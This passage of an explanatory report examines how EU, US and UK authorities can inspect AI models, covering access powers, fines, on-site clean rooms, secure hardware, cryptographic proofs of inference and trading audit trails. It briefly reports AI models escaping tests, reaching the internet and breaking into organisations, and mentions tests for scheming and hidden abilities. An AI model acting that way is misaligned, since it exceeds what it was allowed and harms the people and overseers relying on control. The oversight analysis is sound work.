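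### When the AI Office can examine a model

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can require a developer to supply documents and information about its model. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92*, an online edition of that provision, allows an evaluation in two situations:

- the documents and information do not show whether the developer is complying with the Act
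- the Office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU, from one of the most capable models

The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt an investigation of systemic risk by sending the Office a "qualified alert". An alert needs only a simple majority of the panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, but it must give reasons and the relevant facts. The Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before it requests access to a model. The request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

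These conditions exclude most everyday failures. If a model mistakes 1,500 euros for a price per person, the error probably breaches no duty in the Act, and overspending on a holiday is not a systemic risk. The AI Office could examine the model behind the Lisbon agent only if it had another reason.

### Access as deep as an employee's

Article 92 mentions only APIs and other technical means, "including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, specifies what those means can be. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can include everything the developer's own employees have and go beyond it. The table lists the kinds of access the regulation names, with examples of how an examiner might use each.

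| Access | Possible use |
|---|---|
| API | Send large numbers of test prompts, as a customer could |
| Internal access | Try model versions and tools that customers never see |
| Source code | Check how the developer's software filters requests and applies limits |
| Model weights | Read activations, search for failures with gradients, retrain the model |
| Hosting infrastructure | Confirm which version is running and how well it is isolated |
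| System state during use | Stop a session, change what the system holds in memory and see what the model does next |

This covers white-box access as Casper and colleagues define it. The list does not mention training data, which helped teams in one of the auditing games, or interviews with staff. The AI Office would have to request information about the training data under Article 91.

The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity. The METR and Redwood team needed both protections at OpenAI, where it had to ask the company to lift safety filters and limits on how fast it could process data.

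The Commission can tell the developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's work, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If the logs showed the developer the test questions, it could train the model to answer them or work out what the examiners suspected. But the same logs would help the developer notice if someone used the access to copy the weights. The regulation doesn't require it, but the Commission could address both concerns by keeping its own tamper-evident log and opening it if a theft came to light.

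### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can take them from the scientific panel, from a standing list drawn up after an open call, or through a procurement procedure. To judge an expert's independence, it considers:

- ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer
- earlier appointments by the Commission
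- contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months

Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols. The developer can object that an expert does not meet the criteria, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt.

The European Commission must consider an expert's recent contracts, but they don't automatically rule the expert out, so it will have to decide how strict to be. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research learned much of what they know by working with the leading developers, so a strict reading could exclude some of the most experienced people. A loose reading would bring back the dependence that critics disliked in the OpenAI investigation. Academics could fill part of the gap, and the Commission says most members of the scientific panel work in universities. But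 probably few academics have examined a leading closed model from the inside, because developers have rarely allowed it.

### Fines and the company's defences

The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% figure is the higher of the two for any company with turnover above 500 million euros. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed 9 billion euros.

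Christoph puts the maximum fine at 1% for developers that refuse access or withhold information, but Article 101 applies the full 3% maximum to them too. If the maximum fine for refusing were only a third of that for breaking other rules, a developer with something serious to hide might choose to refuse.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential information removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see almost the whole file unredacted, if they agree not to share it with the developer. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

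The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before it opens formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Under Article 93 it can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

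### Information requests, but no inspection so far

The AI Office began using its powers quickly, but it has used only the mildest of them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In them, it asked more than 30 developers how they protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after release (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

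In October the AI Office turned to the summer's incidents, which included the Hugging Face intrusion and a case in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and broke into three organisations. The two companies had earlier volunteered some documents, but the Office found these inadequate and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November the Office had asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists its questions: how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

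OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the Commission's requests for information could decide whether the AI Office inspects a model. The Office can use Article 92 to check compliance only if it first finds that the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, and documents that a company volunteered may not count as Article 91 information. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not announced an evaluation of any model.

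Three policy groups want the EU to move faster. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, they argue that the strictest duties in the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU must be able to verify those declarations. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that they may have to wait. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

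### Models in testing and agents built by others

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office could inspect the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI never planned to release this model. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market.

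The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties of advanced developers last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a May incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. According to Stanciuc, the summer's incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

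The Commission's reading makes sense for a model that a company later sells, since the most dangerous period may come before the sale. It is harder to apply to a model that no customer will ever use. But the AI Office wouldn't need that reading to examine part of the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part in the attack, and the Office would have a much stronger claim to inspect it if OpenAI offers it in the EU.

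Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raised another difficulty with Soares. A developer threatened with restrictions on a model can say that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. The old model is still an investigator's best evidence. OpenAI kept the weights of its research model in encrypted form, but another company might delete its model's weights, so an authority would need to order the company to preserve them, and do so within days of an incident.

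Article 92 covers models, so it does not apply to the faulty spending check in the sample log, which is part of the travel company's scaffolding. Because the company built its own agent on a rented model, it answers to a national authority instead. Article 74 of the Act lets national authorities see a system's source code when documents and tests have proved insufficient, but only if the system is high-risk, and a booking agent is not.

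The travel company could complain to the AI Office about the model it rents. Mätzler notes that the Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. But a formal complaint must allege that the developer broke the Act, and a misread budget would probably not qualify. For an investigator studying an ordinary agent, the EU has extensive power in one area but none in most others.

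### The United States: agreements, reports and subpoenas

No US federal law gives an agency a right to access models like the one in Article 92 of the EU AI Act. The main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST announced the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when the center was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release.

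Voluntary testing can produce useful results, including for agents. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with other techniques could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In this case the government tested a complete agent. The EU's power over models would not by itself have guaranteed such a test.

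But CAISI cannot require a company to give it access. The company decides how much to show and can end the arrangement. An agreement about major releases also might not have covered OpenAI's research model, which was never going to be released.

The states can demand more documents from developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models used internally. These summaries could alert officials to a model the public doesn't know about. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets officials run a developer's models to check its claims.

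Two bills in Congress would create new supervisors. One of them, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would have the government license private Independent Verification Organizations to check developers, so the government would need to hire fewer experts itself. If developers chose and paid their own verifiers, each verifier would have a commercial reason to be lenient. The checks would be much more useful if someone else chose the verifier and a verifier could lose its licence for a lenient report.

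The second bill, by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Neither bill is law.

The strongest federal tool now in use is the Federal Trade Commission's power to demand documents and testimony. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs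 testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC is relying on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. It could use internal emails, test results and sworn testimony to show that a company promised safeguards it did not have. It could also ask what managers knew and when, a question that OpenAI's terms excluded from the METR and Redwood investigation. But the FTC could not learn from documents and testimony whether a model would repeat its behaviour under different instructions. That requires running the model, and the FTC's powers were not designed for such experiments.

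### The United Kingdom: expertise without compulsion

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models by agreement, and no law requires developers to give it access. It has more technical experience than most regulators and led the auditing game about models that hide their abilities.

Companies have sometimes given the institute considerable access. According to the same OpenAI account from 2025, the institute tested safeguards against biological misuse on versions of models with some protections removed, and could read the reasoning of the system that monitors the models. It submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. This is deeper access than customers have, and OpenAI had an incentive to give it because the results helped improve a product.

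The company still controls the timetable, so the institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute also has no legal remedy if a developer refuses to share a model or information about an incident.

| Authority | What it can compel | What it gets by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, and access to general-purpose models up to and including the weights | Documents that developers volunteer |
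| US CAISI | Nothing | Tests of models and agents, often before release |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony, in consumer protection cases | Whatever a company offers to settle its concerns |
| California and New York | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Further explanations from developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Tests, sometimes with safeguards removed |

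### Should evaluators work inside the laboratories?

Some developers now say they would accept a legal duty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. These evaluators could examine a model during training. Apollo Research's main point after the Hugging Face intrusion was that tests shortly before release come too late to do this.

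So far, companies have publicly committed to much less. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company that signed can still decide that testing a particular model is not appropriate.

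The main objection to embedded evaluators is that, without a law, the companies choose them and can end the arrangement. Reuters' sources also described how OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to control publication. An evaluator with a staff pass sees far more than one who visits for six days, but also works every day among the staff of a company that can revoke the pass.

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections that would also suit embedded evaluators. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting their new job. A new body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US company accounts, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would help, but the evaluators' independence would depend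 most on whether a public authority appoints them and whether they can report to it without the company's permission.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised the opposite objection to Amodei's plan, calling it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. A developer with a large safety staff can meet requirements that a smaller rival would struggle to meet, and may persuade the government to adopt the developer's practices as the standard.

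That is a good reason to examine the details of any law that a leading developer proposes. It is a better argument against letting the government block training, which could stop a competitor from catching up, than against inspections. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which is little for anyone who trains a leading model. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, as SB 53 does for some duties. If Amodei wanted inspections that Anthropic could control, the remedy would be to have someone else choose the inspectors.

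### Trade secrets, theft and a shortage of experts

Developers have reason to resist compulsory access because their weights and training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers, testing laboratories and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. A developer could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share directly.

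The comparison is imperfect because a company picks its own security firm and negotiates the contract, whereas it can only object to an expert whom the Commission appoints. An expert who later joins a competitor will still know what they saw, and the EU's confidentiality duties reduce this risk but don't remove it. Trading firms raised similar concerns when a US regulator sought easier access to their code. A sensible rule would require an authority to explain why less access would not answer its question. Regulation 2026/1755 comes close by requiring access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

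Theft is a more serious danger than disclosure to a competitor. Whoever steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and a second copy on a government's computers gives thieves a second target. But the regulation provides for access to the weights and doesn't explicitly require that the Commission receive a copy. Examiners could work on the developer's machines, and engineers are developing ways to inspect a model without taking it away. Examiners can also answer many questions, such as how often a model misreads a budget, without the weights.

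The shortage of expert staff is the hardest objection to answer. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the office had more than 140 employees in June, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, roughly four times the unit's size in June. He considers outside experts who can evaluate the most advanced models even scarcer.

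Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but must get the resources and expertise to use them at once. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It could also borrow experts from the scientific panel and focus on the few model families behind most agents.

A small staff can manage a limited evaluation of one model in this way. The same staff would find it much harder to examine several developers' unreleased models for months while also reading incident reports from more than 30 companies. In AuditBench, the AI investigator often did no better with access to a model's internals than with ordinary chat, so an authority that demands the weights before it has people who can interpret them might learn very little while taking on the risk of a leak.

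## Can a regulator inspect a model without taking a copy of it?

The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, take up about 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. A copy at the AI Office would give thieves a second target, and nobody can revoke stolen weights the way an issuer can revoke a stolen credential.

The weights can stay with the developer, and auditors can already work on its premises. Remote interfaces for white-box tests are only partly built, secure hardware for audits is still being researched, and cryptographic proofs have serious limits.

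An auditor may still learn sensitive information when the weights are protected. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can retrain a model and study its safety filters also learns how to get around them. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack.

### Working on the company's premises

Gomez and colleagues describe a "clean room" in which auditors use virtual desktops on a separate network. The desktops give access only to approved parts of the model, and the company disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture. For the most sensitive material, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, auditors would go to a secure room at the developer's headquarters, similar to the rooms governments use for classified documents. Auditors who only check policies and staff records would not need to enter the clean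 room.

This arrangement can let auditors run the full range of white-box tests, but the company sets up the machines, so auditors have to trust it to load the model that customers use. They also have to trust it not to exploit what it sees of their work. Gomez and colleagues want the company to log everything auditors do in the clean room, whereas the EU's rules let the Commission have such logging switched off.

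These safeguards mainly take up the time of skilled staff. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may have few people who know how to run them, and that those people may be busy. They suggest standard terms, so that nobody has to negotiate each visit from scratch, and a single liaison for the auditors.

The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI is the best-documented example of on-site work. It showed that outsiders can read sensitive transcripts on a developer's premises, but it did not test a clean room for weights, because OpenAI had made the main model inaccessible.

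### Sending tests through a remote interface

An auditor can also work remotely and send tests to the developer. For the Lisbon case, the auditor might ask the developer to run 5,000 bookings through the model and train a probe on the activations to tell whether the model had read the budget as a total or as a price per person. The developer's software would check that this was an approved kind of test, run it and return only the probe's accuracy. Charnock and colleagues call this "structured access".

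Returning the activations themselves would be riskier. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, W:

y = Wx

If the interface returned both x and y, the auditor could solve for W, given as many independent examples as there are numbers in x. If x has 8,000 numbers, a few long documents could supply enough examples, because the model produces a new x and y for every token. Even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, according to research cited by Charnock and colleagues.

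An interface that returns only summary results protects the weights better, but it makes unexpected results harder to investigate. If a probe's accuracy is strangely low, an auditor can't look through the activations to find out why and has to request another approved test.

The developer also still runs everything, so it could use a different model or alter the result, much like the developer in Goyal and colleagues' experiment who reported the answer to a different case. The developer's main costs would probably be building the interface and having staff review unusual requests.

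Evaluators have tried parts of this approach. Apollo Research had limited access to the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini while testing whether the models schemed against their users or developers. OpenAI capped Apollo's query rate, which makes it harder to extract large amounts of material. Gomez and colleagues treat the arrangement as a precedent, but the reasoning was text, so it didn't test remote access to activations or gradients.

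### Running the audit inside secure hardware

Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents are hidden even from the owner of the machine. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software it loaded there. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses these two features to bring a secret model and secret tests together:

1. The processor loads the audit software and signs a hash of it, along with a public key created inside the sealed area.
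2. The developer and the auditor check the signature with the chip maker's public key. They also check that the hash matches software they trust.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. Only the software in the sealed area can decrypt them.
4. That software runs the tests in a sandbox, so that neither a malicious model nor malicious test code can tamper with the rest of the system.
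5. A single combined result comes out.

The auditor learns the score without seeing the weights, and the developer doesn't see the questions. During an on-site visit, the questions stay hidden from the developer only if it agrees not to watch.

A score does little to show whether the developer's code really applies a spending limit. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) instead puts an AI auditor inside the sealed area. The AI reads the private files and answers a limited number of yes-or-no questions. It also produces a signed hash chain that ties its reasoning to the files it examined. The researchers tried this on the code behind published papers, treating the code as private. The signature would show that nobody had altered the AI's answer, but the AI could still have misread the code.

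Secure hardware reduces the need to trust the developer but requires both sides to trust the chip maker. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the maker's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia's documentation for its H100 chip's secure mode excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". This matters in an audit because the developer or its cloud host usually has the machine in its own building. A regulator could ask for the test to run in an independent data centre, but then an encrypted copy of the weights would leave the developer's premises.

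There does not yet seem to be a published figure for how much secure hardware slows down an audit of a leading model. Hashing the weights adds little to the delay, since *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does it once at startup and reuses the result. In January, Charnock and colleagues thought privacy-preserving tools still needed to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate. For instance, all parties to a secure-hardware evaluation had to be online at the same time. The protocol in *Attestable Audits* can also run on a quantized model, a compressed version with less precise weights, but the result then only approximates how the full model would perform.

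Developers may end up paying for some of this technology to protect themselves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research with the security company Pattern Labs on servers that can read encrypted data only after proving that they are trustworthy. One aim of the research is to keep model weights safe. noze quotes the accompanying document's description of itself as "just a sketch". Outside evaluators have little practical experience with such systems on leading models, and Brundage and colleagues want developers to start piloting the advanced audit methods that might depend on these systems.

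### Is the audited model the one customers use?

A developer could give auditors a careful model and sell customers a cheaper one. It can rule this out by publishing a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to that model without revealing the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which concerns companies that adapt models for clients, requires the provider to publish this hash before it signs any contract, so that it can't tamper with the model for a particular client. In an audit, the developer should likewise publish the hash before it knows who will test the model or how.

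The auditor then states the hash in the report, and the machines that serve customers must report the same one. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which is not the similarly named paper above, explains how they could do this. The serving software is open source and runs in secure hardware. It calculates the hash of whatever weights it loads and includes that hash in the signed attestation. Anyone can read the code to confirm that it reports the hash correctly.

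If the developer quantizes the weights to make the model cheaper to run, the hash changes completely, even if the model behaves almost the same. The developer would therefore have to commit to every version it sells, and the auditor would have to test each one or explain why the differences don't matter. One advantage is that a new hash is easy to detect, so it could signal when an audit finding should lapse. Brundage and colleagues want this to happen automatically when the assumptions behind a finding no longer hold.

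Matching hashes on one server don't show which model runs on the developer's other servers. A developer could run the inspected model on a few servers for the regulator and serve customers a different one, so the regulator also needs to check answers that customers received.

### Proving where an answer came from

A cryptographic proof of inference ties a single answer to the committed weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as:

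y = F(W, x, r)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, W is the committed set of weights, F is the model's calculation and r is a number that fixes any random choices. The developer computes a proof that the equation holds, and the regulator can check the proof without having W. If the proof is also "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing else about the weights. Unlike an attestation, the proof doesn't require trusting a chip maker.

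The largest demonstration is FlashProve, which Anthropic built with outside researchers and announced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Solberg reports that FlashProve proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token. The table compares FlashProve with two other systems from November 2026. The FlashProve figures come from Solberg and Song, who are developing rival systems.

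| | Anthropic's FlashProve | Solberg's Sable | Song's FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 400.7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 0.6 billion for a full proof |
| Time | 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server takes to read the same text | 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | 450 seconds for one proof |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | About 8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Designed to, but not yet proved for this version |
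| What it checks | One token by default | The whole answer | Random samples of the calculation |

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a similar overhead of 70 to 95 times. On one H100 chip, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second when it processes many requests together. This overhead is too high to run FlashProve on every request, but low enough to run it on a sample.

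The time needed to prove a model run has fallen quickly. In a test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's system is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. The developer also has to prepare the commitment, which can take longer than computing a plain hash. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about training, this took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 400 billion parameters would take 14 to 16 hours, but the developer would only have to do this once.

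A regulator could use proofs for spot checks by booking trips like any other customer, keeping the answers and later demanding proof that the audited model produced a random selection of them. A developer that had served a different model couldn't produce these proofs by rerunning the requests on the audited one, unless it gave the same answers. Solberg puts the cost of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, so 1,000 of them would cost $64. But these proofs suit only open-weight models, because about 20,000 of them would be enough to reveal a closed model's weights.

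A more basic difficulty with the proofs is that models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can depend on the order in which the chip adds them. FlashProve and Solberg's system therefore produce proofs about a version of the model converted to whole numbers. Solberg's converted model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases and scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with the original's 83.2%. A proof about the converted model applies to the model customers use only if the developer serves them that version.

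Song tries to avoid the conversion by checking random pieces of the calculation that the server actually ran. If half of the pieces are wrong, the chance that 105 random checks miss all of them is 1 in 2^105. Even if the developer secretly makes 2^64 attempts, its chance of success stays below 1 in 2^40. But the method doesn't guarantee catching a developer that cheats on just under half of the calculation. Lowering the threshold to a tenth, with the same chance of a miss, takes more than six times as many checks.

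None of these systems is ready for a long agent session. Solberg gives FlashProve's working length as 1,024 tokens and tested Sable on up to 16,384 tokens. A booking agent that reads several hotel websites can easily exceed both lengths.

### The same weights in a different agent

None of the four methods detects configuration drift if applied only to the weights. If the travel company deletes the line "treat the budget as a total" from its agent's standing instructions, or gives the agent a tool that charges cards without confirmation, the hash still matches and every proof about the model remains valid.

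A company can commit to more than the weights. Song's commitment also covers hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each token. *Trusted Model Environment* suggests that the owner of a private system prompt publish a separate commitment to it. The travel company could hash its instructions, tool list, permissions and scaffolding, combine the hashes in a Merkle tree and publish the root with each new version of its agent. An auditor would see that something had changed, but would still have to read the new instructions to judge whether the change was dangerous. Companies adjust prompts and tools often, so the auditor could have a lot to read.

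Tool results are harder to cover with a proof. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems prove only the model's own calculation. A dishonest provider that also runs the agent's tools could invent their results and steer what the agent does next. Song explicitly leaves the truth of outside tools' outputs out of scope. A proof could therefore confirm that the model responded correctly to an invented hotel price. A receipt signed by the hotel would expose it.

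## How did financial supervisors gain access to trading data and trading code?

Trading firms used software to make decisions long before anyone sold AI agents. Their supervisors wanted a reliable record of what that software did, and some also wanted to read its code. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share and option markets, can now trace almost any order from the customer's instruction to the final trade or cancellation. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, tried to make trading code available for inspection on request but gave up less than five years later.

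### Before the audit trail

For decades the SEC collected trading records by sending brokers questionnaires known as "blue sheets", after the colour of the paper. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that an electronic format replaced the paper in the late 1980s, when trading volumes were rising quickly. Regulators still use it to ask about a particular security and period, and brokers report the trades and identify the customers behind them.

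Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they are of little use against spoofing. A spoofer places large orders to create a false impression of demand, then cancels them once the price has moved, so the evidence is in the cancelled orders.

Regulators also had some records of orders, but in separate systems. Two of them came from settlements with the SEC, which required FINRA's predecessor in 1996 to build an audit trail for Nasdaq-listed shares and a group of options exchanges in 2000 to build one for options. To combine sources, investigators had to convert them to one format and then match the records, sometimes without a shared field. The SEC describes this work as slow and prone to error.

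### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, with some shares selling for a penny and others for $100,000.

SEC and CFTC staff published their joint explanation on 30 September, almost five months later. They traced the fall to an investment company that was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the trading volume. The program therefore sold faster, although few new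 buyers had arrived. The fall then spread to shares, where many automated traders stopped trading.

The futures trades were easier to reconstruct than the share trades, because these contracts trade on a single exchange that keeps a complete record. The shares had traded on many exchanges and private venues, which kept records in different formats and had clocks that disagreed. With prices changing several times a second, investigators could not simply sort the records by time.

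Even the September report missed that a trader had been spoofing the same futures market on the day of the crash. US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, in 2015, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

### Fourteen years to build a database

The SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, Rule 613, on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. The first version would have required firms to report most events in real time, and the SEC estimated that the system would cost about $4 billion to build. The final rule of July 2012 gave firms until 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) sets out the main requirements:

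- Exchanges and brokers report every quote and order, and everything that happens to it, including changes, routing, cancellation and execution.
- Each broker and exchange has a unique code that appears in every report.
- Each account holder, and anyone with discretion over the account, also has a unique code.
- Firms synchronise their clocks and record times to the millisecond or finer.
- The reports allow a central database to link all the events in an order's life.

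The SEC told the exchanges and FINRA, which compete with one another or regulate one another's members, to design, own and run the database together. They submitted a plan in 2014 and a replacement in 2015, which the SEC approved in November 2016. In January 2017 they hired Thesys Technologies to build the database, called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), but they replaced Thesys with FINRA in February 2019. Brokers began reporting in stages in June 2020. The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the SEC proposed it.

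The CAT covers shares and options but not futures. If the flash crash happened again today, the CAT would show how it spread through the share market, but not the sale of 75,000 futures contracts or Sarao's orders, which would still fall under the CFTC's jurisdiction.

### One order from start to finish

In an invented example, a customer asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares for at most $20 each. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which splits it between two exchanges. The table shows simplified versions of the reports.

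| Time | Event | Reported by | Order and route numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Customer's order for 1,000 shares received | Broker A | Order A17 |
| 10:00:00.020 | Order sent to Broker B | Broker A | Order A17, route R5 |
| 10:00:00.031 | Order received | Broker B | Route R5, order B88 |
| 10:00:00.040 | 600 shares sent to Exchange X | Broker B | Order B88, route R6 |
| 10:00:00.041 | 400 shares sent to Exchange Y | Broker B | Order B88, route R7 |
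| 10:00:00.042 | 600 shares bought at $19.98 | Exchange X | Route R6 |
| 10:00:09.500 | Order for 400 shares cancelled | Exchange Y | Route R7 |

No firm sees the whole sequence. Exchange X doesn't know the customer, and Broker A may not know which exchanges Broker B used. But each firm that passes the order on shares a number with the firm that receives it. Because R5 appears in both brokers' reports, the database links A17 and B88 as the same order. It then uses R6 and R7 to add the exchanges. The CAT's plan calls this a "daisy chain". The database then gives all seven events a single number, the CAT-Order-ID, so an investigator can retrieve them together.

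If Broker B mistypes R5, the chain breaks. The database checks the reports by noon on the day after the trade and flags errors, which firms have a few days to correct. Regulators receive the final, linked version on the sixth trading day after the order, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). Before the CAT, the main audit trail for shares took eight days and covered less.

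Until recently the database also produced a provisional linked version the day after a trade. The exchanges said they did not need it, and dropping it saves an estimated $2 million to $3 million a year. Regulators can still order a provisional version after a major event, typically within 14 hours, at an estimated cost of $8,000 to $12,000 each time. They can also search the raw, unlinked data.

Regulators use another code, the CAT Customer ID, to follow one customer across several brokers. Each broker's software scrambles the customer's tax number before sending it, so the CAT never receives the number itself. The CAT then scrambles the result again to produce the ID. If the same customer buys through Broker A and sells through Broker C, both orders have the same ID. Without this link, someone could place the spoof orders through one broker and make the real trade through another, and neither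 broker would see anything odd.

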